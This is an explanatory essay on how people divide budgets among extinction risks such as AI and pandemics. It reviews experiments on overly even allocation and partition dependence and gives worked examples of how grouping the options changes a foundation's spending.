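The table applies this rule to two invented cases. In both, spending the whole budget on pandemics would raise the chance of surviving a pandemic by twice as many percentage points as spending it all on AI would raise the chance of surviving AI.

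| | High risks | Low risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving AI, without spending | 10% | 98% |
| Chance of surviving a pandemic, without spending | 30% | 99% |
| Gain if AI gets the whole budget | 20 points | 0.2 points |
| Gain if pandemics get the whole budget | 40 points | 0.4 points |
| Complacency for AI | 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 | 0.98/0.002 = 490 |
| Complacency for pandemics | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 | 0.99/0.004 = 247.5 |
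| **Best division (AI / pandemics)** | **62.5% / 37.5%** | **0% / 100%** |
| Overall survival with the best division | 10.1% | 97.41% |
| Overall survival with an even split | 10.0% | 97.32% |

With high risks, the first quarter of the budget goes to AI, which raises its complacency from 0.5 to 0.75. AI and pandemics then share the remaining three quarters equally. With low risks, spending the entire budget on pandemics raises their complacency only from 247.5 to 248.5, still far below AI's 490, so AI gets no money.

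### How people divided the money

Elga and colleagues tested people in the United States online, 2,072 of whom passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organisation with 100 million dollars to divide among three independent disasters, and did six such problems from a set of 120. In the first experiment, which had 783 people, participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability.

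Participants correctly gave more money to the disasters where spending helped more. But they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive.

Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one disaster gets everything and 1.10 when three get equal shares. The best divisions averaged 0.83, about as even as a split of 68, 22 and 10 percent. The participants' divisions averaged 1.03, about as even as a split of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Some of this evenness may come from averaging across people. If half of them put everything on one disaster and the other half put everything on another, the average looks like an even split.

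Elga and colleagues compared the two influences by fitting a simple formula that treats addressability and the chance of survival separately. Participants' divisions of the money responded to addressability about 80 percent as strongly as the best divisions did, but to the chance of survival only about 27 percent as strongly. Simply adding the survival chances instead of multiplying them would have led participants to put all the money on the most addressable disaster, so that mistake doesn't explain their choices.

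A second experiment tested whether a better description would help. One group of 797 people saw the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances that it would happen. Another 492 also saw how many times greater the whole budget would make each chance of survival, which shows where the first dollar should go. Neither group did better. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, because 59 percent of those who saw it failed the check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

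Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk. That would spare them the multiplication, but the experiments didn't test the idea.

### When the risks are small

The experiments used much higher risks than most published estimates. In one problem, the three disasters had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which leaves humanity less than a 0.1 percent chance of surviving them all. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader objected that risks of 10 percent or less can be added with little error. If returns don't diminish, the best plan is then to spend everything on the risk that each dollar reduces most.

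Elga replied that if humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small increase in the 90 percent raises the overall chance of survival by 10 percent more than the same increase in the 99 percent. If the lower chance is 80 percent instead of 90, the advantage is about 24 percent. For the 98 and 99 percent in the table, it is only about 1 percent, so a slight difference in what the money achieves against each risk would matter more.

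The objection weakens the case against only one of the participants' two mistakes. When risks are small, neglecting the chance of survival hardly matters, but spreading the money too evenly can do more harm. An even split achieves 98 percent of the best division's improvement in the high-risk column, but only 75 percent in the low-risk column. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, which is a good reason to spread money to some extent, and Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

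*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports an experiment with lower risks and real money. Participants played 100 rounds with a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent risk of "extinction", which would wipe out their accumulated bonus and end their chance to earn more. In each round, every 2 pence they invested halved the risk. Spending 4 pence therefore brings a 10 percent risk down to 2.5 percent, so if a 2.5 percent risk is worth reducing, the best investment against a 10 percent risk in the same position is 4 pence higher. But participants invested too much against the small risks and too little against the larger ones, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

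### Spreading money over whatever is listed

If people tend to spread money evenly, their budgets may depend on how someone grouped the options. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found this in several settings. In one study, people divided donations among one international charity and four local ones. The international charity got 21 percent on average when all five were listed separately, but 55 percent when the four local ones were listed under one "local" heading. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, suggest that the same tendency affects how people divide money, choices and belief, which would connect these results to partition dependence in probability estimates.

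Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated another of the 2005 studies, on university financial aid, in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*. Their 121 participants were mostly students at an American college. Each person divided an aid budget among six ranges of family income. One list split incomes up to 75,000 dollars into five ranges, and the other split incomes above that amount instead.

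| Row | Lower incomes split | Share of aid | Higher incomes split | Share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $15,000 | 32.6% | Up to $75,000 | 49.4% |
| 2 | $15,000–30,000 | 22.6% | $75,000–85,000 | 22.5% |
| 3 | $30,000–45,000 | 17.5% | $85,000–100,000 | 13.7% |
| 4 | $45,000–60,000 | 13.2% | $100,000–120,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | $60,000–75,000 | 8.8% | $120,000–145,000 | 4.7% |
| 6 | Over $75,000 | 5.3% | Over $145,000 | 2.2% |

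Families with incomes up to $75,000 got 94.7 percent of the aid on the first list and 49.4 percent on the second, close to the original study's 95.9 and 47.7 percent. People gave the most to the poorest families and less to each row after that, but they seem to have paid more attention to a row's position than to the incomes in it. The second row got almost the same share on both lists, although it covered incomes of $15,000 to $30,000 on the first and $75,000 to $85,000 on the second. Someone who ranks a list of dangers and then gives each a little less than the one above could make the same mistake.

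In another experiment, Xing and colleagues showed 98 people both lists and told them which to use based on the last digit of their student number. The shares were still 93.0 and 51.7 percent, so knowing that the grouping was arbitrary didn't reduce its effect much.

In *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, Li (2022) repeated three of the 2005 studies online with 607 Americans. The effect appeared again but was smaller, at 2.1 standard deviations instead of 3.5 in the financial aid study and 0.4 instead of 1.3 in the charity study. One possible reason is that the original aid study asked students about their own university, which online participants might never have heard of, as a reviewer of the plan points out in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022). The 2005 work also found a weaker effect on wine choices among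 people with more experience of wine, but Li found no sign of this.

*Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) reports three other experiments, in which 300 people chose candies that were grouped into bowls in different ways. The grouping did not affect adults' choices, even when the method closely matched one of the 2005 studies.

Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior*, asked 80 adults to share 12 food tokens fairly among four kinds of zoo animal. Two kinds had a box each and the other two shared a third box. An equal split among the animals would put 6 tokens in the two single-animal boxes combined, while an equal split among the boxes would put 8 there. The adults put an average of 6.16 tokens there, showing no effect of the grouping. They showed no effect with five tokens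 either, but children did, and it was stronger in younger children.

In the zoo task, the animal is obviously the unit that matters, not the box. A list of extinction risks has no such natural unit, since "engineered pandemic" could count as one danger or twenty. The financial aid task therefore seems the closer comparison, although its participants had no specialist knowledge and were dividing money that wasn't theirs.

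Evidence from real budgets is harder to interpret because an even budget can have a sensible purpose. Companies with several divisions often use money from the strong ones to support the weak ones. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, attribute this to a general tendency to divide resources evenly. But *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* explains relatively even budgets as a credible way for top management to communicate with its divisions.

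Grouping can matter even when people pick only one option. In an experiment reported in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, by Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, people chose one of six charities to receive a donation. When the three animal charities had separate lines and the three environmental ones shared a line, 85 percent chose an animal charity, compared with 53 percent when the grouping was reversed. A tendency to spread choices evenly can't explain this, because each person chose only one charity. Further experiments suggested that people take separate lines as a sign of what others usually choose.

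### One budget, three lists

Suppose a foundation has 90 million dollars for reducing extinction risk and divides it equally among the lines on its list.

| Lines on the list | Money for AI | Money for pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| AI; engineered pandemics | $45 million | $45 million |
| AI; engineered viruses; engineered bacteria | $30 million | $60 million |
| AI misuse; loss of control of AI; engineered pandemics | $60 million | $30 million |

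AI's share falls from half to a third when someone divides pandemics in two, and rises to two thirds when someone divides AI instead. The dangers and the projects that the money could pay for are the same in every row. A weaker tendency towards equal shares would still have some effect. If the foundation's considered view is that AI should get 60 percent, but equal shares have a weight of 0.3 in its decision, AI gets 57 percent on the first list and 52 percent on the second.

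Moving from the first list to the second improves the division of money, by luck, if pandemic projects do more good per dollar, as in the earlier low-risk example, and makes it worse if AI projects do.

Another problem with comparing risks line by line is that many projects reduce more than one. According to a forum summary of Alexandrie and Eden's chapter, a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness lowers the chances of mild, catastrophic and extinction-level outbreaks at once, so there is no clear figure for spending on each. The same problem arises when a foundation splits pandemics by type of pathogen. Suppose that, for the same price, better air filters would lower the risk from engineered viruses by 0.02 percentage points and from engineered bacteria by 0.01, while an AI project would lower AI risk by 0.025. The AI project looks better if the foundation compares single categories, but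 the filters reduce the total risk by more, 0.03 points.
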